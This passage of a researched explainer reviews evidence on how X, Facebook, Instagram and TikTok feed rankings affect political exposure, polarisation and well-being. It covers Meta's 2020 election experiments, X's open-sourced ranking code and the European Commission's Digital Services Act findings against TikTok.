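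This complicates the other studies because a chronological feed, the usual baseline for measuring amplification, already contains some of the ranking's earlier effects. An experiment that only switches the ranking off could find no effect even if the ranking had changed people's opinions years before.

Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that people who had chosen the chronological feed reacted differently to the same posts. They were older, better educated and keener on news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. X could settle the matter by randomly assigning new users to one feed or the other before they follow anyone.

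### Whether the tilt came from Musk

Gauthier and colleagues also collected the first 100 posts on each feed from several hundred participants. The ranked feed favoured conservative posts, but it had a larger effect on other kinds of material.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
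| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Liberal posts were still nearly twice as common as conservative ones on the ranked feed. The larger change was in news, which fell by more than half. Posts on the ranked feed also had nearly five times as many likes on average, as expected from a ranking that rewards engagement.

Personalisation makes the tilt hard to see from any single account. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political material on Democrats' ranked feeds, compared with 5.4% on their chronological ones, so a Democrat's ranked feed could be more conservative than a chronological one and still show mostly liberal posts. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), a smaller study using volunteers' data, found that for 51 far-left users, the ranking amplified posts from far-left accounts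 they followed by about 22%. The estimate was rough, ranging from 5% to 43%.

Huszár and colleagues found the right gaining more in 2020, two years before Musk bought the company, so his politics, though an obvious explanation for the tilt, may not fully account for it. Subtracting the 2020 result from the 2023 one would not isolate his contribution, because the first counted people reached by politicians and the second counted posts of all kinds. X could have made a direct comparison if it kept the holdout running, but it is not known to have published one.

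In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi says he thinks the ranking promoted whatever drew engagement, which in America in 2023 happened to be conservative content. If he is right, the same method could push another country's users to the left. His explanation fits both studies, although neither tested it. In the same article, the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán notes that X constantly changes its ranking, so the effect could be different today.

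The evidence about Musk's own posts is more direct. In February 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that engineers had boosted his posts by a factor of 1,000 after one drew fewer views than a post by President Biden. Musk called the article bogus. Milli and colleagues were running their audit that month, and they reported in a 2023 preprint that the ranking amplified Musk's account more than any other "by a wide margin". A deliberate boost could explain this, but so could a ranking that rewards engagement, since his posts draw a lot of it.

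### The code released in 2023

Twitter published much of its ranking code on 31 March 2023, partly in answer to such suspicions. Readers soon found labels that marked posts by Musk, by Democrats and by Republicans. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to measure how changes affected each group, and the company removed them. Even if that was true, a company that checks how every test affects its owner's reach can favour him by rejecting the changes that reduce it, without writing a boost into the formula.

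The release also showed how much Twitter valued each kind of engagement. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* reported that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes. By August 2026, according to Antipov, a reply counted as much as five reposts or 10 likes, so X had greatly reduced the reward for posts that start conversations, including arguments. Outsiders could only guess at such changes on Facebook after 2020.

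But published weights go out of date quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted that Twitter had already changed the file once by the time the essay appeared. It also warned that people could use the information to game the ranking.

### The move to Grok

*X's algorithm source code drops*, published by PPC Land, reported that on 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish a new version of the code within a week and update it every month. The new system uses a transformer, the type of model behind chatbots. This transformer is adapted from Grok, the model made by Musk's company xAI. X said it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and that the model now determines what is relevant from each user's past behaviour.

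This describes only how the system makes its predictions. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found that X still adds up the predictions using weights chosen by engineers. In the version it examined, the weights covered 22 actions.

Users across the political spectrum complained that January that their reach had collapsed, that X was censoring them or that their feeds were full of low-quality posts. According to LexisNexis, Musk replied that "the algorithm is dumb and needs massive improvements", but that users could at least watch X try to improve it, which no other social media company allowed.

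The January code came without the weights, the training data or the final model. In May X added a small trained model that people could run, and in August it added the working weights, its filtering rules and the code it uses to train the full model. Antipov describes some of the choices this revealed. X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow its author, and moves some posts by little-known authors up towards about 15th place in the feed. Posts that X labels as spam may stay visible to the author's followers but disappear from strangers' feeds, which could explain why some users found their posts had suddenly stopped reaching new people.

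### What the code cannot show

Even the August release doesn't show which posts the feed favours. Gregor Wiedemann of Leibniz-HBI had made the same point about the January version, arguing that any bias is now in the trained model. X trains that model on its users' behaviour, but it supplied synthetic data for experiments instead of users' records.

A reader of the code could therefore rule out an explicit bonus for Republicans in the published formula, but not a model that has learned to predict more replies to Republican posts. Huszár, Milli and Gauthier and their colleagues could detect such a tilt in their studies without any code, because they compared what people saw.

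Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reports that Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said the company published the code so that people could audit and criticise it, and that X would listen. X also introduced "Under the Hood", which lets some users download a summary of the labels that may have limited their posts' visibility. This helps users who suspect that X is hiding their posts, but it doesn't show what the ranking puts in other people's feeds.

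Outsiders also need to know whether X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026 Musk promised to release X's entire codebase after a security review and to let third parties check that it matched the live system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Hutchinson noted in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (2026) that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

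An update in early December 2026 shows why such a check matters. Peter Mick, who posts unofficial readings of each release, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that X now labels posts that fish for replies. According to X's description, the ranking ignores predicted replies to posts with that label. This would be one of the most direct attempts by any platform to stop rewarding people for provoking a response. But the public code omits the final switch that turns the rule on, so Mick could only guess that it was in use.

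## The 2020 US election experiments on Facebook and Instagram

The outside experiments on X relied on a setting that any user could change. In 2020 Meta, then still called Facebook, itself altered the feeds of tens of thousands of volunteers for academics studying the presidential election. The changes greatly affected what the volunteers saw but had no detectable effect on how polarised they were. Meta treated this as good news about its platforms, while critics disputed how much it proved.

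### Who controlled the research

Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the team of outside academics and chose its 15 other members. The academics designed the studies with Meta's researchers. The lead academics on each paper had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta gave up any right to block a result. The teams also registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, so that nobody could search the data for a convenient finding afterwards.

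Meta paid for the project and held the data. The academics took no money for their work on it, but Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) disclose in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* that nine of the academics among them had other financial links to the company, such as grants, consulting fees or shares. The academics never had individual users' raw data on their own computers. They checked the code, and sometimes watched over a shared screen while Meta's staff ran it. Other researchers can now apply to analyse the study's data in a secure online system, according to ICPSR's *Data from U.S. 2020 Presidential Election Facebook and Instagram Study Now Available*.

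Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, the project's independent observer, attended about 350 online meetings. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but described the arrangement as "independence by permission", and did not think it should be a model for others. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. The company also would not let the academics invent new ways of ranking posts, so they could test only changes that were already available.

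In one example Wagner gave, a team asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have done something with network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Meta's researchers had also suggested finishing the feed experiments first, and told him they expected these papers to show the smallest effects. They had an innocent reason, since experiments are quicker to analyse, but the order meant the first headlines were about null results.

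### Three changes to the feed

The first papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. Three of them reported experiments that ran from late September to late December 2020. Each experiment compared volunteers on an altered feed with a control group on the normal ranked one. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the results. The table shows those for Facebook.

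| | Chronological feed | No reshared posts | Fewer posts from like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from like-minded sources (53.7% in the control group) | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Posts from sources on the other side (20.7% in the control group) | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| Untrustworthy sources | Up by more than two-thirds | Down | Down by about a quarter |
| Uncivil posts | Down by almost half | – | Down by about a tenth |
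| Time on Facebook | Down substantially | Down by about 5% | No significant change |
| Affective polarisation | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |

Andrew Guess of Princeton and his colleagues ran the chronological-feed experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to the university's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). People on the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms, liked and commented less, and spent some of the time they saved on TikTok and YouTube. Their knowledge of the news, views on political issues and likelihood of voting did not change significantly.

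The results on content partly support both sides of the argument about ranking. Facebook's ranked feed contained far more incivility than the chronological one, and Milli and colleagues later found a similar pattern with anger on Twitter. But the ranked feed also contained less material from untrustworthy sources, probably because Facebook's ranking demotes such sources and a chronological feed can't.

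The second experiment removed every reshared post from participants' feeds. Facebook's own staff had warned in 2018 that misinformation was unusually common among reshares. Participants did see less from untrustworthy sources, but they also saw much less political news of any kind and ended up knowing less about current events. Reshares had evidently carried a good deal of accurate news as well.

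### Cutting back on like-minded sources

The third experiment addressed Eli Pariser's old fear that people hear only from their own side. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first measured how common this was among all American adults on Facebook. A program at Meta estimated each user's politics, and the researchers classed friends, groups and pages as like-minded if they leaned the same way as the user. The median user got 50.4% of posts from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. Only about 7% of what the median user saw was political.

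About a fifth of users (20.6%) got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. With 231 million Americans using Facebook each month, that is more than 47 million people, though Nyhan and colleagues call such extreme patterns infrequent.

In the experiment, Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of half of the 23,377 participants. It moved them as far down as it could without leaving some feeds nearly empty. On a typical day, a participant in this group saw 92 posts from like-minded sources, compared with 143 in the control group. The replacement posts came more often from sources with no clear leaning than from political opponents. Participants in this group became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, which limited how much the experiment could change their habits.

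Nyhan and colleagues then compared the two groups on eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarisation, extremity and belief in false claims about the election, and found no significant differences. They could confidently rule out an effect larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any measure, and most of their estimates were within 0.03 of zero. They also looked for effects in subgroups, such as strong partisans or people with poor digital skills, and none of these 272 comparisons was significant either.

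A later study from the project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political advertisements from people's feeds. Stray and colleagues note that this didn't change polarisation either.

### Does ranking separate left from right?

The fourth paper of July 2023 was observational. Sandra González-Bailón, David Lazer and their colleagues tracked links to political news across 208 million American users. For each link they counted the users who could have seen it because a friend, group or page had posted it, then those who did see it, and then those who clicked on it or reacted. If the audience became more one-sided between the first count and the second, the ranking was a likely cause.

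González-Bailón and colleagues found that the audiences for political news were already sharply divided, and that conservatives were the more isolated group. Conservatives also made up most of the audience for stories that fact-checkers had rated false. By the researchers' measure, the audiences of the news sites conservatives saw were about 35 percentage points more conservative than the audiences of the sites liberals saw. The researchers concluded that ranking and users' own choices each increased the separation.

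Messing (2023), who co-wrote Facebook's 2015 study of the same question, disputed the part about ranking in *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*. He objected that González-Bailón and colleagues' main result counted audiences for whole websites. A site such as YouTube carries both left-wing and right-wing videos, so its total audience can look balanced even if no liberal and conservative ever watch the same video. When González-Bailón and colleagues counted individual pages instead, the separation was already higher before ranking, and ranking added nothing meaningful overall.

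In their published reply, González-Bailón and Lazer pointed out that the overall figure combined opposite effects. Ranking increased separation for links from friends and pages, and greatly reduced it for links from groups. They also noted that the cluster of stories with an almost entirely right-wing audience grew after ranking, whichever way they counted. Both sides read the data correctly. The average effect of ranking on separation was close to zero, but this does not mean that ranking had no effect.

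### Objections to the null results

Three months is a short time to change political attitudes held for decades, but the length of the experiments can't be the whole explanation, because seven weeks on X's ranked feed shifted some opinions. Leaving that feed did not shift them back, and all of Meta's experiments likewise took something away from people who had used Facebook for years. Nyhan and colleagues similarly warn that cutting like-minded posts might reduce polarisation less than adding them would increase it. They chose to cut posts rather than add them for ethical reasons.

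Participants also lived among people whose feeds had not changed, so the experiments missed most spillovers, as any test on a small share of users does. To measure them, Meta would have had to change the feed for a whole country, or at least for whole communities.

A chronological feed is also arguably a poor alternative to test. A contributor to Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* pointed out that on Facebook it mixes every post from every group with news from friends, and does nothing to limit people who post constantly. Its failure to reduce polarisation doesn't show that a better-designed ranking would also fail. Meta had ruled out testing such a ranking, and later experiments with purpose-built rankings did reduce polarisation slightly.

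### The emergency changes of 2020

The most damaging objection is that Facebook altered the control group's ranked feed, with which the chronological feed was being compared. Around the election, Facebook made 63 temporary changes, which it called "break glass" measures, to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud and other inflammatory material. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes in their paper.

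The public knows details of only 12 of Facebook's 63 "break glass" measures. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, describes them from a leaked congressional memo that he helped to write. Facebook demoted posts in proportion to the likelihood, as estimated by its software, that they were hateful or incited violence. It demoted posts containing key phrases about voter fraud until 30 November, and ranked publishers lower if they scored badly for news quality. It withdrew many of these measures within weeks, then restored some of them after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

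In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate set of Meta's data to estimate how much this mattered. They found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% between election day and early March 2021. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, and part of that gap may have been temporary.

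If the emergency measures cut the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the experiment, that share would have been roughly 22% lower than the chronological feed's without them, instead of 41% lower. With the chronological feed's share set at 100, the ranked feed's share was about 59 during the experiment and would have been about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76) without the measures.

The real correction could be smaller or larger. By Bagchi and colleagues' dates, the drop began 40 days into a 91-day experiment, which would make the correction smaller. But a later paper from the same project, as Iyer describes it, suggests a larger one. It found that views of the most widely shared misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the election, about when Facebook was introducing the measures. The two groups of researchers also defined untrustworthy content differently.

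Guess and colleagues stood by their results. They replied that they had always described the findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested, and they had warned in their paper that a different ranking might have given different results. However, readers could not have known from this general warning that the ranking had changed during the study. Based on the figures above, the ordinary ranked feed would probably still have contained less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, but the difference might have been only half as large.

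The emergency measures may also have affected the findings on polarisation. If they made the normal feed calmer than usual, switching away from it would have had less effect on polarisation. Nobody has measured this, and researchers outside Meta cannot repeat the comparison with an ordinary feed.

### What the results rule out

In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the experiments added to evidence that key features of its platforms do not "alone" cause harmful polarisation or meaningfully affect political attitudes. Meta had planned to publish this statement before the papers, but held it back after the academics objected strongly. *Science* disagreed with Clegg's interpretation, and Wagner said that it went beyond what the papers showed.

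The experiments rule out the popular hope that switching off a single feature for a few months would make the average American user noticeably less hostile to the other party. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently exclude effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on all their measures. Affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so 0.12 is equal to nearly six years of that rise. Their estimate for affective polarisation was much closer to zero, but an effect equal to one year's rise, repeated every year, would be important and very hard to detect in a three-month study.

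The experiments also do not show what years of use had already done to the participants, what would happen if everybody's feed changed together, or what happens in countries with weaker institutions than the United States. Meta has not funded anything comparable in those countries. The volunteers may differ from other users, since only 1.3% of the 14.6 million Facebook users invited to the feed studies agreed to take part.

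### Paying people to leave

Another part of the project tested the effect of Facebook and Instagram as a whole by paying people to stop using them. Allcott and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered $150 to a randomly chosen 27% to stay off it for the six weeks before the election. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the experiment measured the effect of staying off for the other five.

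People who left Facebook knew less about recent news, by 0.098 standard deviations. They were also less likely to believe some false stories, including the claim that voters had cast millions of fraudulent ballots, but their overall improvement in spotting falsehoods was not statistically significant. People who left either platform took part in politics less, mostly because they posted less about it and signed fewer online petitions, but they were just as likely to vote.

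Affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations on both platforms, which was not significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. In Allcott's earlier experiment, before the 2018 midterm elections, leaving Facebook reduced polarisation over political issues by 0.10 standard deviations. The new experiment found no such effect. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people hear so much about politics elsewhere during a presidential election that losing one source makes little difference.

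Leaving Facebook may also have reduced Donald Trump's vote. The estimated effect was equivalent to 1.3% of his voters switching to Joe Biden, but it narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. The effects on related opinions, such as approval of Trump, were very small, so this result could easily be due to chance.

People who deactivated their accounts felt slightly better. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) reports that emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, and by 0.041 for Instagram users. The Instagram result was not significant overall, but it was larger (0.111) for women aged 18 to 24. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, which reports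 a similar experiment during the 2022 French election, combines the results of such studies and estimates an average gain of 0.05 standard deviations.

### Paying for everyone to leave

In all of these experiments, each person left while most of their friends stayed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, studied what people would pay for everyone to leave together. They asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The students' answers had real consequences, because the researchers would later make some of them a random offer and hold them to what they had said.

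| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when others on campus are also asked to | $39 | $37 |
| What they would pay for all participants on campus to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |

The first row gives economists' usual measure of what a free product is worth to its users, and by that measure both apps look valuable. But the last row shows that, on average, the same users would pay to have the app gone.

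These answers are consistent, because the first question and the last compare using TikTok with two different situations. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to an average user, the prices imply the following:

| Situation | Value to the student |
|---|---|
| Nobody on campus uses TikTok | $0 |
| Everybody uses it, including this student | −$24 |
| Everybody uses it except this student | −$79 |

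A student can choose only between the last two situations, and using TikTok is $55 better than being left out, so each student sensibly stays. By the usual method, TikTok's benefit to 100 such students would be $5,500, although together they would pay $2,400 to be rid of it. The method leaves out the harm that users do to anyone who leaves, and counts students' fear of that harm as enjoyment.

Students who didn't use the apps suffered from them too. When the researchers included these non-users, the average amount students would pay for a campus without TikTok rose from $24 to $43. Among users who wanted an app gone but kept using it, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason. As a check, the researchers asked about a maps app, and only 5% of students wanted to live in a world without it.

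This problem differs from the one in the potato-chip model, where people keep scrolling because they lack self-control. A student with perfect self-control would still have this problem, because no individual can choose a campus without TikTok. The problem is a second reason to doubt that engagement reveals what people want.

The averages hide a lot of disagreement. Only 46% of Instagram users would pay anything for a campus without it, and the average of $6 is small. The answers about TikTok are also hard to reconcile. In the pricing exercise, 60% of its users valued it negatively, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. College students are unusually close to their peers, so older users might answer differently.

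Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that regulators should restrict design features that make people afraid of being left out, even where platforms compete for users. Their experiment tested neither these features nor ranking. A switch to chronological feeds would not by itself remove the students' reason to stay on the app, because their friends would still be there.

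## TikTok's For You feed and European law

TikTok's main feed, "For You", can show any public video to any user, regardless of who their friends are. It learns what to show mainly from how long each person watches. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that the feed breaks the Digital Services Act by leading people into rabbit holes of videos about subjects such as sadness and body image. TikTok denies this, and the case is still open.

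### A feed that learns from seconds of viewing

Facebook traditionally ranked posts from a user's friends, groups and pages, so the user's choices limited what could appear. TikTok selects from a far larger pool of public videos, and a new user gets a full feed without following anyone. TikTok said in 2020 that it considers what people watch, like, share and comment on, along with details such as a video's captions and sounds. It gave finishing a longer video as an example of a strong sign of interest.

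TikTok fills the screen with one video and plays it automatically, and the measurement ends when the viewer swipes to the next one. This produces unusually clean data. Several Facebook posts can share a screen, so Facebook can't be sure which one a person is reading. Someone who watches each TikTok video for eight seconds provides about 260 measurements in 35 minutes without tapping a button.

In December 2021 the *New York Times* journalist Ben Smith published a formula from an internal document called "TikTok Algo 101". TikTok confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had written it for non-technical staff. The formula was a simplified version of the real one:

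score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

E(playtime) is the predicted viewing time, and each V is a weight. The document's two stated goals were to bring users back and get them to spend more time.

Guillaume Chaslot, the former YouTube engineer, told Smith that such a system tries to get people addicted rather than give them what they really want. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, thought the formula was reasonable but ordinary, and attributed TikTok's success to its huge volume of data and to users willing to take recommendations. McAuley seems right about the formula, which adds YouTube's viewing time to Facebook's weighted sum.

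With invented values of 10 points for a like and 1 point for each second of viewing, and leaving out the other terms, two videos might compare like this:

| | P(like) | Predicted seconds watched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy sketch | 0.10 | 8 | 9.0 |
| Video about loneliness | 0.02 | 20 | 20.2 |

The viewer is five times as likely to "like" the sketch, but the video about loneliness scores much higher because they will probably watch it for longer. They may be enjoying it, or they may be unhappy and unable to look away.

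TikTok's feed is also harder for other people to check than Facebook's, where two friends see some of the same posts because they know some of the same people.

### Test accounts and sad videos

The *Wall Street Journal* tested the feed in 2021 with more than 100 automated accounts. It gave each one a date of birth, a location and a set of interests, but the accounts showed TikTok these interests only by lingering on some videos and skipping others. The best-known account posed as a 24-year-old in Kentucky and lingered on sad videos. After 224 videos and about 36 minutes, 93% of the videos TikTok showed it were about sadness or depression.

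TikTok replied, fairly, that real people have more varied interests than the software did. Karan Vombatkere and colleagues (2024) used viewing records donated by 347 people to estimate that TikTok was following their known interests, of any kind, in 30 to 50% of the first thousand videos it showed them. Real feeds were therefore much more mixed than the Kentucky account's.

Amnesty International has since run two audits with accounts registered as 13-year-olds. In the first, published in November 2023, researchers used automated accounts that simulated an interest in mental health. After five or six hours, nearly half of the videos TikTok showed these accounts were about mental health and potentially harmful, about ten times as many as it showed accounts that did not simulate this interest. Researchers also ran accounts by hand in Kenya, the Philippines and the United States. When they rewatched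 such videos, these made up more than half of the feed within 3 to 20 minutes.

This is a better test than the *Journal*'s because the comparison accounts show that the system was responding to what the accounts watched. But the researchers judged which videos were "potentially harmful", and that category can include videos that comfort someone.

For the second audit, published in October 2025, Amnesty's researchers manually ran three accounts in France. Within 15 to 20 minutes of the researchers starting to watch sad videos, all three feeds were almost entirely about mental health. Two accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes. Dittmer (2026), who writes for Amnesty, notes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that TikTok has repeatedly disputed such findings and pointed to its content rules and user tools.

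Three accounts are enough to show that this can happen quickly, but not how often it happens to real teenagers. None of the audits tested whether a real teenager with the same history would have chosen happier or sadder videos than TikTok recommended, although this kind of comparison changed the conclusion about YouTube.

### TikTok's own research on compulsive use

Some evidence about real users comes from TikTok's internal documents. In October 2024 several American states sued the company over its effects on children. Kentucky's complaint quoted the documents in redacted passages, but the redaction was faulty and reporters at Kentucky Public Radio could read the text.

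According to the complaint, TikTok found that people form a habit of using the app after watching 260 videos. The state's lawyers went further than the company's term "habit" and said that users who reach this point are likely to become addicted. TikTok's research also found that "compulsive usage correlates with a slew of negative mental health effects", including poorer memory, less empathy and more anxiety. One employee followed several accounts that posted sad material and wrote that it took 20 minutes to drop into a "negative" filter bubble. The employee also wrote that they had been feeling cheerful before the videos lowered their mood.

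The documents included results from a test of TikTok's 60-minute reminder for teenagers. Average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a drop of 1.4%. A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent."

TikTok said the complaint quoted misleading passages from outdated documents and took them out of context. The research on compulsive use is also correlational, so anxious people may just use the app more. The reminder test is harder to dismiss because TikTok itself measured the tool's effect and found that it was very small.

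### Romania's annulled election

Because feeds are private, outsiders can miss an election campaign just as they can miss what a teenager is shown. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election with 23% of the vote. Polls had put him in single figures, he had declared no campaign spending, and he had been largely absent from the television debates. Much of his campaign took place on TikTok, which had about 9 million users in a country of 19 million. Voters and journalists whose feeds contained no Georgescu videos had little warning of his support.

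The constitutional court annulled the vote on 6 December, two days after the president released intelligence documents about the campaign. The documents described payments to influencers and about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become active shortly before the vote. Suspicion fell on Russia. The investigative site Snoop later reported that tax officials had traced one of the influencer campaigns to money from the National Liberals, a mainstream party with its own candidate in the race. Romania reran the election in May 2025 without Georgescu, and the centrist Nicușor Dan won.

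The intelligence documents covered alleged coordination but not ranking, which coordination can affect. If thousands of fake accounts like and comment on a video, the system may count this as real interest and show the video to strangers. If those strangers watch it to the end, the video can keep spreading without more fake engagement. TikTok could estimate how much coordination and ranking each contributed by removing the fake engagement from its records and recalculating the scores, but nobody has published such an analysis. The Irish regulator refused the researchers Goanta and Iamnitchi access to data about the election. In December 2024, the Commission opened its own inquiry into TikTok's handling of election risks, and the inquiry was still open in early 2026, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

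### What the Digital Services Act requires of a feed

Four articles of the act deal with recommender systems, in addition to the rules on researchers' access to data.

| Article | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms, except small ones | Explain the main criteria for recommendations in plain language, and any options users have to change them |
| 34 | Very large platforms | Assess the risks of their services every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks |
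| 35 | Very large platforms | Take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks |
| 38 | Very large platforms | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling |

The risks in Article 34 include harm to elections, minors and people's physical and mental well-being, and platforms must consider how the design of their recommender systems affects each one. The act does not ban ranking by engagement, infinite scroll or any other common feature of a feed. To win a case, the Commission has to show that a company assessed a risk badly or did too little about it, but not that a feed made a particular person ill.

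TikTok responded to Article 38 in August 2023 by letting European users switch off personalisation and instead see videos that are popular where they live and around the world. The personalised feed remains the default. Even when users have a clear right to an alternative, it can be awkward to use. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make its non-profiled feeds easier to reach and to stop returning Facebook and Instagram users to the personalised feed after they had chosen the alternative.

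China required an off switch almost 18 months before the European duties applied to TikTok, in rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022. Companies must let users turn off personalised recommendations and delete the labels that describe their interests. The rules also forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction, a direct ban with no equivalent in the European act. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, had to offer the switch on Douyin, its version of the app for China. But the rules also require companies to promote "mainstream values" and many of them to register their algorithms with the state, so they give both users and the government more power over the feed.

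### Addictive design and minors' accounts

The Commission opened its proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches*. In 2026, it announced three preliminary findings about the app's design and safety. These are formal accusations, not verdicts, and TikTok can answer them.

The first came on 6 February and concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission argues that constantly "rewarding" users with new videos shifts the brain into "autopilot mode" and can lead to compulsive use. It says TikTok ignored signs of such use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also considers TikTok's screen-time tools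 too easy to dismiss, which fits the small effect in the leaked reminder test.

The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change its recommender. A TikTok spokesperson called the Commission's findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

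The July finding was about other people's access to teenagers. TikTok lets minors make their accounts public, which may let people without a TikTok account see their videos, and it can recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. In *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission calls for minors' videos to be visible by default only to people they have accepted, and for TikTok to stop recommending those videos in the For You feed. A judge in New Mexico addressed a similar danger by banning Meta from recommending teenagers' accounts to adults they didn't know.

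TikTok promised to work constructively with the Commission on this issue. According to BHRRC's *EU preliminary findings under Digital Services Act find TikTok in breach*, TikTok said that accounts for under-18s are private by default and that videos by younger teenagers can't appear in the For You feed. This addresses part of the concern, but not the part about 16- and 17-year-olds who choose a public account.

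### The rabbit-hole finding

The third finding, on 6 November, was about the ranking itself. Officials told Martin (2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*) that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommender, and that they knew of no regulator elsewhere that had done so.

The European Commission reasons that the more someone interacts with one type of video, the more of it TikTok recommends. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes the risk as "endless and repeated exposure" to subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. Investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including the trends "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok". Officials were worried about runs of hundreds or thousands of such videos, though a single one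 may be harmless.

The Commission isn't asking TikTok to delete anything, which separates the case from arguments about censorship. Showing people fewer legal videos on a subject they keep watching still has a drawback. A lonely teenager may find comfort in videos by other lonely teenagers, and a system that can't distinguish comforting videos from harmful ones will reduce both.

Officials say they obtained TikTok's internal documents and data. They did not need the exact algorithm. Psychiatrists, psychologists and system designers helped them study some 20,000 videos. The officials are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. The company data may have let them see what real users received, which Amnesty could not see. But the public summary doesn't give the share of users who fell into rabbit holes, so outsiders can't yet judge how common the problem is.

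The Commission accuses TikTok of failing to assess the risk properly and to reduce it. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk report, in which the company calls runs of similar videos "Concentrated Content" and accepts that repeated viewing may harm well-being even if every video follows the rules. TikTok rated the risk to users from a broad group of problems, including this one, as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

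Isola found little support for that improvement. TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which spaces out videos on sensitive themes, but the company did not disclose how much repetition it allows. Its evidence for the lower rating included its removals of videos that broke the rules on self-harm. Dispersion applies to videos that TikTok doesn't remove, so removals aren't evidence that dispersion works. TikTok also reported how many people used its other tools, but not whether those tools changed their feeds.

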